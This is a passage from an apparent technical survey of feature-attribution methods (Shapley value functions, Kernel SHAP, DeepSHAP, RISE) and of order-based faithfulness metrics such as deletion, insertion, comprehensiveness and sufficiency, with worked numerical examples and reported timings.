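The Shapley axioms do not resolve the disagreement between faithfulness metrics. The Shapley-value estimates are the same as the scores from LRP's positive-weights rule, so both methods do well or badly on the same tests.

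### The value of a subset

The axioms say how to divide the output once every subset has a value, but they don't say what that value is. It depends on what replaces the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi found so many answers in use, with such different results, that they called the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. Three are common:

- A *baseline* value function fills in fixed values, as in the running example.
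- A *marginal* one draws the missing values from background data, ignoring the values of the kept features, and averages the outputs.
- A *conditional* one also averages, but draws the missing values as they would occur alongside the kept ones.

The marginal and conditional versions agree if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a small example where they are not. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. In the data the two features are always equal, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. For the input (1, 1), the three versions give:

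| Value function | Neither kept | x1 kept | x2 kept | Both kept | Scores for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Under the conditional version, knowing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, so x2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input of the program, and setting x2 does not change the output. Averaging over the other inputs without conditioning gives the effect of that intervention, however the features are causally related in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version but estimated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. Janzing and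 colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right quantity and that attempts to improve it by conditioning make it worse.

Other papers argue the opposite. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that baseline and marginal versions overemphasise the model's algebra at the expense of the statistical structure. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that the marginal version can mislead when features depend strongly on each other, because it runs the model on implausible combinations of feature values. Even the two-feature example needs the model's output at (1, 0), an input that never occurs.

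Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. Suppose a model's feature X3 is always the product of X1 and X2. The marginal version keeps X1 and X2 and draws X3 at random, so nearly every input it tries is impossible, and the model learned nothing about such inputs in training. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

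Conditional Shapley values require a separate distribution for every subset of features, and these distributions are usually unknown. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) estimates them with large models pretrained on tables. Estimating them directly from the training data works poorly. If each of an input's values is unique in the data, fixing any one of them leaves only that input, and the formula then gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi saw a related problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features had no effect on the output but still received non-zero conditional scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical.

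Conditional scores also depend on which redundant features are included. If a model outputs A·B, where A and B are independent coin flips worth 0 or 1, and both are 1, each feature scores 3/8. Adding a feature C that always equals B raises A's score to 5/12 and gives B and C 1/6 each, though no prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same function could therefore report different influence for a sensitive feature, depending on whether a perfectly correlated feature was included.

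The baseline and marginal versions seem easier to defend as descriptions of what a model computes, since changing x2 in the two-feature example would not change the output. The conditional version makes more sense for asking what a feature's value reveals about the prediction. Choosing a fixed baseline also involves judgement. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the baseline for a rejected loan applicant could share the applicant's age, so that only features the applicant can change receive credit.

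### Permutation sampling and Kernel SHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n features requires the value of all 2ⁿ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. TreeSHAP avoids this for tree-based models by using their structure to compute exact values quickly, in either a marginal or a conditional version, but other models need estimates.

*Permutation sampling* follows the order-of-arrival reading directly:

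1. Draw a random order of the features, and a background example to supply the missing values.
2. Starting from the background example, switch the features one at a time to their actual values and record each change in the output.
3. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each feature.

The average over sampled orders is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. The scores from each order sum exactly to the difference between the two outputs, so checking the sum cannot reveal sampling error. With ten orders in the running example, x1 might come before x2 in six. The scores would then be (1.2, 1.8, 2), which ranks x2 above x1 even though their exact Shapley values are equal.

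*Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together by regression. Let z_i be 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if it is missing. The method fits a linear model

g(z) = φ_0 + Σ_i φ_i·z_i

to the values v(z) of the subsets, minimising Σ_z π(z)·[v(z) − g(z)]² with the weights, or *kernel*,

π(z) = (n − 1)/[C(n, |z|)·|z|·(n − |z|)]

where |z| is the number of kept features and C(n, |z|) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with this kernel and every subset included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and full subsets, so g must match v on both. Subsets of middling size count least. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a subset of five has about 0.0014.

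In the running example, each of the six subsets in between has a weight of 1/3. Matching the empty and full subsets requires φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 + φ_3 = 5, and the squared errors then add up to

φ_1² + (φ_1 − 3)² + φ_2² + (φ_2 − 3)² + 2·(φ_3 − 2)²

This is smallest at (1.5, 1.5, 2), which also satisfies the constraint. But the fit is poor. When only x1 is kept, the linear model predicts 1.5, but the true output is 0. When x1 and x3 are kept, it predicts 3.5, but the true output is 2. Even exact Shapley values can therefore poorly predict how the output will respond to a particular change.

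Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of subsets. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) writes the regression in matrix form, where each row of X lists which features a subset keeps, W holds the weights and F holds the outputs. The weighted least-squares solution is (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWF. The regression can make better use of a limited number of model runs than averaging over feature orderings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found a penalised version much more accurate on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used 3 of 100. The kernel also matters, since LIME, which fits the same kind of linear model with different weights, divided non-linear effects differently.

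### Superpixels

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, far too many for either method to score individually with a reasonable number of runs. Users therefore often group the pixels into superpixels and score those. One way to hide a superpixel is to replace it with the average of its neighbours, as in the mapping Lundberg and Lee describe for LIME.

Grouping features can change their ranking. In the running example, x3 comes first when the three features are scored separately. If x1 and x2 formed one superpixel, the group would come first, with a score of 3 to x3's 2. A heatmap that gave every pixel its group's score would show x1 and x2 at 3 each. A comparison between Kernel SHAP on 50 superpixels and LRP on single pixels therefore tests the grouping as well as the method.

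### Versions that use gradients or propagation

Two popular members of the SHAP family don't evaluate subsets at all. *Expected Gradients*, also called *Gradient SHAP*, builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled. Expected Gradients also averages over baselines drawn from the data:

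φ_i = E[(x_i − x′_i)·∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Each sample takes a background example x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, computes the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to the input, and multiplies it by the difference in feature i between the input and x′. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the link to Shapley values by cutting each feature into many tiny steps and treating every step as a player. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of that larger game approach Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink. These scores can differ from the Shapley values of the game in which each feature is either present or absent. For the function (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values of the present-or-absent game are 170 and 46.

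*DeepSHAP* adapts DeepLIFT, the relative of LRP that compares the input with a reference input. Lundberg and Lee's version computes Shapley values for small components of the network, such as a single activation function or max-pooling unit, and converts them into multipliers. It passes these back through the layers by the chain rule, then multiplies each feature's resulting multiplier by that feature's difference from the reference. Software can repeat this for several background examples and average the results.

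With a baseline of zero, every version gives (1.5, 1.5, 2) at the input (1, 1, 1). Their scores differ if x1 is raised to 2, which raises the output to 8. x1 then adds 3 if it is included before x2 and 6 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5. x2 adds 0 if it is included before x1 and 3 if it is included after, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Expected Gradients instead gives x1 a score of 2 × 3 × 2/3 = 4 and x2 a score of 2, because the first hidden neuron is active for the last two-thirds of the straight line from the baseline. DeepSHAP gives the same scores because the neuron's activation rises by 2 while its total rises by 3, from −1 to 2, and that ratio is also 2/3.

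| Version | What it uses | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | Scores at (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, all orders | outputs only | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 4.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, all subsets | outputs only | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 4.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Expected Gradients | gradients | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |
| DeepSHAP | weights and activations | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |

The first two versions rank x3 above x2 at (2, 1, 1), and the other two rank them equally. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but this example is such a network and its DeepSHAP scores are not the Shapley values.

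DeepSHAP also lacks the guarantees of the Shapley axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product x1·x2·x3 with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. A layer-by-layer calculation gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies x2 and x3 first. The Shapley value of the whole function is 1/3 for each input. You et al. found the same dependence on grouping in AttnLRP.

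The name SHAP covers both perturbation-based and propagation-based methods. A benchmark that reports a result for "SHAP" may have tested something closer to LRP than to Kernel SHAP, and the variants may not rank close together. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know which version was used, the background data, what counts as a feature and, for sampled versions, the number of model runs.

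### Credit for the wrong features

Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a user study as well as with axioms. In one task, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. They scored 5, 4 and 0, so the group earned $5, and the Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0. Participants' divisions agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find SHAP's attributions plausible, but it doesn't show that the attributions are faithful to the model.

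Kumar and colleagues doubt that the axioms suit explanation. Additivity singles out the Shapley value, but a sum of two games has no obvious meaning here, and they cite game theorists who described the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and have mean zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so all the features get equal scores whatever their values. At the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. An even split is reasonable for judging which features the product needed, but it doesn't help someone decide which input to change. The sign of a score doesn't help with that either. For the model 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input x = 1 has a score of +2, but raising x lowers the output.

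Shapley values can give credit to features that the model ignores when they are computed with the conditional value function. With a baseline or marginal value function, adding an ignored feature to any subset doesn't change the subset's value, so the feature gets exactly 0 by the dummy axiom.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a harder objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it without losing that guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. One of their classifiers outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x1 is 0 and x3 is 1. At the input (1, 0, 1) it outputs 0, and the only minimal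 sufficient set is {x1, x2}. So x3 is irrelevant, but if all inputs are equally likely, its Shapley value is 0.125, compared with −0.25 for x1 and −0.375 for x2.

"Irrelevant" here does not mean unused. The classifier reads x3 whenever x1 is 0, and the Shapley value averages over such cases. A defender could say that 0.125 is a correct summary of them. That defence is less comfortable with a newer example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. If x1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 when x2 is 0 and 1.5 when x2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone fixes the output at 1, and x2 has no influence unless x1 changes. With all inputs equally likely, the calculation is:

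| | Nothing kept | x1 kept | x2 kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

x1 adds 0.25 if it arrives first and −0.25 if it arrives second, so its score is 0. x2 adds 0.5 or 0, so its score is 0.25. A reader would conclude that only x2 mattered. A simple removal check contradicts this, since changing x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1 while changing x1 to 0 moves it to 1.5.

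The group has extended the result beyond small tables. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that an irrelevant feature can have the largest absolute score. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the relevant feature again scores 0. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the criticism that the examples are artificial by arguing that there are a vast number of them. But their number is little evidence of how often trained models behave this way, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

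The second half of the reply concerns what a score of 0 means. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never contributes to score 0, but Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a feature can also score 0 because its contributions cancel, as x1's do. They do not claim that such cancellation is common. They also stress that the meaning of a zero depends on the value function, and that methods with different notions of irrelevance should not be benchmarked against each other. On this view, the examples count more against a common reading of Shapley values than against the values themselves.

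Estimation error adds to any problem with the definition. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values on Boolean classifiers that allow exact calculation, and the two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### A repair based on sufficiency

The critics have since narrowed their criticism to the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps Shapley's formula but uses a new value function, which sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. For a model with numerical outputs, the prediction counts as unchanged if the output stays within a tolerance the user chooses. A feature then scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. In the example where x1 alone fixes the output, x1 now scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

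The repaired scores measure something different, and the tolerance matters a great deal. Suppose each feature in the running example can be 0 or 1:

| Tolerance around the output of 5 | Minimal sufficient sets | Scores for x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {x1, x2, x3} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 2 | {x1, x2} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | {x1, x2} and {x3} | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

The order changes from a three-way tie to x3 last, and then to x3 first. The scores also sum to 1 rather than to the output of 5, so they no longer measure how much of that output each feature accounts for.

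Létoffé and colleagues describe a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates these scores by sampling. For complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, because checking every possible input would take too long. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small flower dataset to 0.0 on the digits. They conclude that the two tools' rankings have essentially no correlation, which is an overstatement for the simplest datasets but fits most of the others. Low overlap would be expected because the two value functions define importance so differently, and the experiment did not separately test which ranking was closer to the models' behaviour.

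## Randomised input masking, and what the three methods cost

Like Kernel SHAP, RISE runs the model on many partly hidden inputs, but it takes a weighted average instead of fitting a regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the method in *RISE*, along with the deletion and insertion scores that many later comparisons use. In one example, the classifier ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. RISE can also explain a single word in an image caption by using the probability of that word as the output.

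### The algorithm

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues' settings give these steps:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, where each cell is 1 with *keep-probability* p = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fades gradually from each cell to the next.
3. Cut out a 224 by 224 window at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction. The result is a mask.
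4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, and record the model's probability for the class in question.
5. Repeat with N masks, average the masks weighted by their recorded probabilities, and divide by the mean mask value.

As a formula, the score of pixel λ is

S(λ) = [1/(N·E[M])]·Σ_k f(I ⊙ M_k)·M_k(λ)

where I is the image, M_k is the k-th mask, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the mean mask value, here 0.5. M_k(λ) runs from 0 for a hidden pixel to 1 for a fully visible one. Petsiuk and colleagues chose N by experiment, and settled on 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

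In practice, multiplying a pixel by zero to hide it gives it the average colour of the training photographs, not black, because zero stands for that average in the images the classifier receives (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*).

The masks are coarse because switching pixels on and off independently produces a fine speckle, and such small changes can alter a classifier's output a lot for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. Masking each pixel independently would also allow 2^50,176 possible masks, compared with 2^49 grids, and a larger space needs more samples for a good estimate.

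### What the score estimates

Suppose for a moment that every mask value is 0 or 1. The sum then includes only the outputs from masks that keep λ, and the division turns it into an estimate of their average:

S(λ) ≈ E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

RISE scores a pixel by the model's expected output given that the mask keeps the pixel. When masks can partly hide a pixel, the score is an average of the outputs, each weighted by how visible the pixel was.

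A RISE score is an expected output rather than a pixel's contribution to the output, so a pixel that the model ignores gets the average output over all masks instead of 0. A pixel that lowers the probability of the class still gets a positive score, though a below-average one. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only relative to each other.

Subtracting the expected output when the mask removes a feature from the expected output when the mask keeps it gives something closer to the feature's contribution. If the masks keep each feature independently with p = 0.5, this difference is the *Banzhaf value*, another game-theoretic way of dividing credit. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) describes it as a player's expected marginal contribution to a set chosen uniformly at random. On real images the difference only approximates the Banzhaf value, because neighbouring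 pixels share a grid cell and are not independent. Covert and colleagues classify RISE by the expected output when the feature is kept, without the subtraction.

Leaving out the subtraction does not affect the ranking. Let K_i be the expected output when feature i is present, R_i the expected output when it is absent, and A the average over all masks. Then A = p·K_i + (1 − p)·R_i, which rearranges to

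K_i − R_i = (K_i − A)/(1 − p)

A and p are the same for every feature, so the two quantities put the features in the same order.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values both average what a feature adds to subsets of the other features. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, 1/2^(n−1), while the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight. With 49 features, about 97% of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets that contain 17 to 31 of the other 48 features, compared with 31% of the Shapley weight. The Banzhaf value therefore depends little on the model's output for nearly complete or nearly empty images. It also lacks the efficiency property. For the product x1·x2·x3 with every input at 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values sum to 0.75 instead of 1.

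### How the keep-probability changes the order

In the running example, if x1 is present, the term 2·x3 adds 2 with probability p, and the pair adds 3 if x2 is also present, which has probability p. The RISE score of x1 is therefore 5p, and x2 has the same score. If x3 is present, the output is 2, plus 3 with probability p² that x1 and x2 are both present, so x3 scores 2 + 3p².

| Keep-probability | RISE scores for x1, x2, x3 | After subtracting the expected output without the feature |
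|---|---|---|
| p | 5p, 5p, 2 + 3p² | 3p, 3p, 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.75 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| 0.8 | 4, 4, 3.92 | 2.4, 2.4, 2 |

x3 ranks first when p is below 2/3, and x1 and x2 rank first when it is above. Nothing about the model changes in between.

The last column explains the switch. As p approaches 1, the masks hide almost nothing, and the differences approach (3, 3, 2), the falls in output when each feature is removed from the full input. As p approaches 0, they approach (0, 0, 2), the rises when each feature is added to the baseline. The keep-probability therefore sets how close the result is to each of the two importance measures that disagreed at the start. A high value gives rankings that do better on tests that remove the top feature, and a low value on tests that keep only that feature.

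Shapley values don't require a single p, because they equal the average of these differences over all values of p from 0 to 1. For x1, the average of 3p is 1.5. The Banzhaf value at p = 0.5 is also 1.5, but the two agree here only because no more than two features interact. Petsiuk and colleagues used p = 0.5 in all their experiments, so their results don't show how much maps of real photographs depend on p.

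### Sampling noise and smooth maps

Even 8,000 masks cover a tiny fraction of the 2^49 possible grids. In the running example with p = 0.5, x3's score is only 0.25 higher than x1's. With 50 random masks, the RISE formula would rank x1 above x3 in about a quarter of runs. With 4,000 masks, it would almost never do so, but a photograph has many more regions, and the differences between them can be smaller relative to the output.

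The formula also adds some noise because it divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, not the actual number. If a model gave the same output for every mask, the map should be flat, but pixels that happened to be visible more often would score higher. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size, and they show cases where the method found the important regions but also highlighted background. Across three runs on ResNet50, the standard deviation of the deletion score was only 0.0005. But that score is an average over the ImageNet validation set, so we can infer little from this figure about how much the map of one photograph varies.

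Coarse masks also make the maps smooth. A mask's value changes by at most about 1/32 between adjacent pixels, so the expected scores of those pixels differ by at most about 1/16 of the average output. RISE therefore cannot show a sharp edge, even if the classifier relies on one.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, suggest that smooth masks suit the convolutional classifiers VGG16 and ResNet50. RISE had poor faithfulness scores on a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that divides the image into patches, and they suspect that smooth masks work against it there. They did not vary the smoothness, so this explanation is untested.

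Smooth maps do seem stable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured how much small changes in the input altered each method's map on eight networks. RISE scored between 0.19 and 0.44 and Gradient SHAP between 0.95 and 1.61, where lower is more stable. Part of that stability comes from a limit on what a smooth map can show, whatever the model does.

### Which step makes the difference

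RISE and Kernel SHAP differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Pihlgren and Främling separated methods of this kind into steps: dividing the image into segments, choosing which segments to hide, hiding them, and turning the outputs into scores. They recombined the steps into more than 300 variants and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three convolutional classifiers.

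The test hides pixels in ten steps, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important. The score is the gap between the average class probabilities in the two runs, in percentage points, and higher is better. The table shows averages over the three classifiers and several ways of segmenting. "Drop" means the fall from the original output to the average output when a segment is hidden.

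| Masks | Drop | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, random | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400, random | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, random | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, in Kernel SHAP's usual order | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

With thousands of random masks, the formula hardly matters compared with the choice of masks. By default, Kernel SHAP starts with subsets that hide or keep a single segment, then moves on to pairs, and so on. With 49 segments, even 8,000 masks in that order hide or keep at most three segments, so they include none of the half-hidden images RISE relies on. With each method's usual masks, RISE would lead Kernel SHAP by 25.6 to 18.8. On the same random masks, its lead shrinks to 1.6 points, so most of RISE's apparent advantage comes from the sampling.

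The formula does matter in the first row. LIME and Kernel SHAP fit about 50 coefficients, and 50 random masks barely determine them. A plain average needs fewer masks. By 400 masks the regressions have caught up with the average, and LIME is slightly ahead.

Segmentation also affected the results. With the RISE formula, giving every pixel in a grid cell the same score gave an average result of 15.9. Using the faded masks to score pixels individually raised this to 17.6, and replacing the grid with superpixels raised it to 18.8. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that studies comparing the original versions of these methods can credit the formula with gains that come from other steps. They used only one test and three older convolutional networks, and left out the random shifts of the original RISE because the other formulas could not work with them.

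### Model runs, access and sampling error

| Method | Passes through the model for one map | Access needed | Work for a new architecture | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | one forward, one backward | weights and activations | a rule for every new type of layer | none |
| DeepSHAP | one forward and one backward per background example | weights and activations | a rule for every new type of layer | from the choice of background examples |
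| Gradient SHAP | one forward and one backward per sample | gradients | none if the model is differentiable | yes |
| Permutation sampling | about one forward per feature, per order | outputs | none | yes |
| Kernel SHAP | one forward per subset and background example, plus a regression | outputs | none | yes, unless it uses every subset |
| RISE | one forward per mask, 4,000 to 8,000 in the original paper | outputs | none, though mask settings may need adjusting | yes |

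DeepSHAP usually needs far fewer samples than Kernel SHAP, according to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022). Kernel SHAP also has to fit a regression, which takes computation that grows with the number of subsets times the square of the number of features.

The main hidden drawback of LRP is that new architectures can require new propagation rules. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven vision transformers and could run AttnLRP properly on only one, ViT-B/16. The published software had no rules for attention within shifting windows, linear attention, or the other variants in the remaining six. The LRP implementation in Captum, a widely used attribution library, would not run on them at all. RISE worked on all seven without changes. A benchmark of recent networks may therefore leave out LRP because nobody has written the rules, and its absence is not evidence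 that it would perform badly on those networks.

### Measured times

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass (*There is More to Attention*, 2025), so one of each should take about as long as three forward passes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) measured the same ratio for LRP. On that basis, a RISE map with 8,000 masks needs about 2,700 times as much computation as an LRP map. Speed also depends on the implementation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* sped up AttnLRP by a factor of 1.5 to 2 by computing it as gradient times input with modified gradients.

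Møller and colleagues timed nine methods on one consumer graphics card. Across four classifiers, RISE took an average of 12.8 seconds per image, about 900 times as long as Gradient SHAP's average of 0.014 seconds. RISE's time ranged from 9.2 seconds on ResNet50 to 16.6 seconds on VGG16. Gradient SHAP took less than twice as long as a single plain gradient, which suggests that it drew only a few samples. If so, it was fast partly because it used few samples, which also made its sampling error larger.

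Nishankar and colleagues report 0.057 seconds per map for AttnLRP, a form of LRP, and 0.67 seconds for RISE. LRP was slower in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), taking 0.38 seconds on ResNet-18, even though that network is small and the hardware was faster. LIME took 28.6 seconds in the same paper. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) reports 0.257 seconds per image for Kernel SHAP with 500 subsets on a vision transformer.

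These figures should not be ranked together, because RISE's running time depends on the number of masks, the network, the hardware and how many masks are processed at once. The two RISE times alone differ by a factor of 19. Comparisons within one study are safer. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports 2.0 seconds for SHAP and 2.8 for RISE on ResNet18, and 4.1 and 10.3 seconds respectively on the much deeper ResNet101. It also describes SHAP's time as growing exponentially with the number of pixels, but its own measurements don't support this, since 64 times as many pixels took only 2.6 times as long.

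Kernel SHAP can also be slow on tabular data. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), it took 57 seconds to explain 1,000 predictions on Adult, a census dataset with 14 columns. On Indian Pines, which has far more columns, it took 43,125 seconds, or about 43 seconds per prediction. Running the model fewer times reduces the time almost in proportion, but makes the scores noisier. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), Kernel SHAP took 0.026 seconds on a time series with 50 runs and 0.006 seconds with 10.

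Instead of drawing masks at random, greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and adds the one that raises the output most. For 64 regions, this takes 2,080 forward passes, about half as many as RISE used on VGG16. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build on greedy search in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*.

Another option is to train a second network to predict the map. Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM took 700 seconds to train for ResNet50 and then a few milliseconds per image, so its total time would match that of RISE after about 76 images. *Transferring Visual Explainability* proposes a network to replace 500-subset Kernel SHAP, which takes much less computation than RISE, so the network would need to produce 1.41 million explanations to make up for its training. Predicted maps carry a different risk, because they are not checked against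 the model's response to the particular image. Møller and colleagues found images on which Ra-NEM highlighted the wrong area.

Computation time also affects the quality of benchmarks. Pihlgren and Främling's experiment needed close to a billion model runs, even though it used only 2% of the ImageNet validation set. Nishankar and colleagues cut the number of repetitions in one of their faithfulness metrics from the default of 100 to 20, partly because the perturbation methods were slow. That made the metric noisier for every method in the comparison, including the fast ones.

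## Metrics that test the order of the features

The most common faithfulness metrics use an attribution only to rank the features. They remove the features in ranked order, run the model after each removal, and measure how quickly the output falls. The original version, *pixel flipping*, worked on binary images and removed a pixel by flipping its value.

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs and called it *region perturbation*. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their scores, and replaced them with random noise one at a time, from the highest score down. They stopped after 100 squares, about 15.7% of the image. On all three datasets, the output fell faster with LRP's rankings than with those of two other propagation-based methods.

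Removal from the top of the ranking is *most relevant first*, or MoRF. Removal from the bottom is *least relevant first*, or LeRF. A good ranking makes the output fall early under MoRF and stay high for as long as possible under LeRF. If f_k is the output after k of n features have gone, the area under the curve is

area = (f_0 + f_1 + … + f_n)/(n + 1)

Samek and colleagues report the area *over* the MoRF curve, which is f_0 minus the area under the curve, averaged over many images. The two areas rank attributions identically if they are computed with the same steps.

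Petsiuk and colleagues' *deletion score* is the MoRF area with the probability of the predicted class as the output, and lower is better. For their *insertion score*, they start from an empty image and add pixels from the highest ranked to the lowest, and higher is better. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) give the example of a photograph of an albatross with a deletion score of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the albatross. They also show that including the first and last points in the area doesn't affect comparisons between rankings, because every ranking starts and ends with the same two inputs.

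### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Tests on text often use one or a few points of the curve instead of the whole area. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, define two such metrics for the k highest-scoring words:

- **Comprehensiveness:** the output for the full text minus the output without the top k words. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency:** the output for the full text minus the output for the top k words alone. Lower is better.

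They either set k to the average number of words that human annotators highlighted in each dataset, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Zhao and Aletras normalise the metrics by dividing each fall by the fall for a blank input, and reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. Readers comparing papers therefore need to check which convention each one follows.

Both metrics depend heavily on k. In the running example:

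| Top features | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 5 |
| x3 | 2 | 3 |
| x1, x2 | 3 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 5 | 3 |

With k = 1, the ranking that starts with x1 has better comprehensiveness and the ranking that starts with x3 has better sufficiency, as before. With k = 2, both results reverse. The ranking that starts with x3 now selects x3 and x1 and has better comprehensiveness, while the ranking that starts with x1 and x2 has better sufficiency.

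The two metrics can disagree on real models too. DeYoung and colleagues found that, on film reviews, gradient scores had better comprehensiveness than attention weights (0.142 against 0.129) but worse sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097).

### The size of the scores makes no difference

None of these metrics uses the size of the scores. In the running example, the Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 2) and the RISE scores at a keep-probability of 0.5 (2.5, 2.5, 2.75) get the same result on every order-based metric, as would (1, 1, 1000). Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) use the fact that only the order matters in *Learn to Rank*, where they train a network to produce rankings with good deletion and insertion scores.

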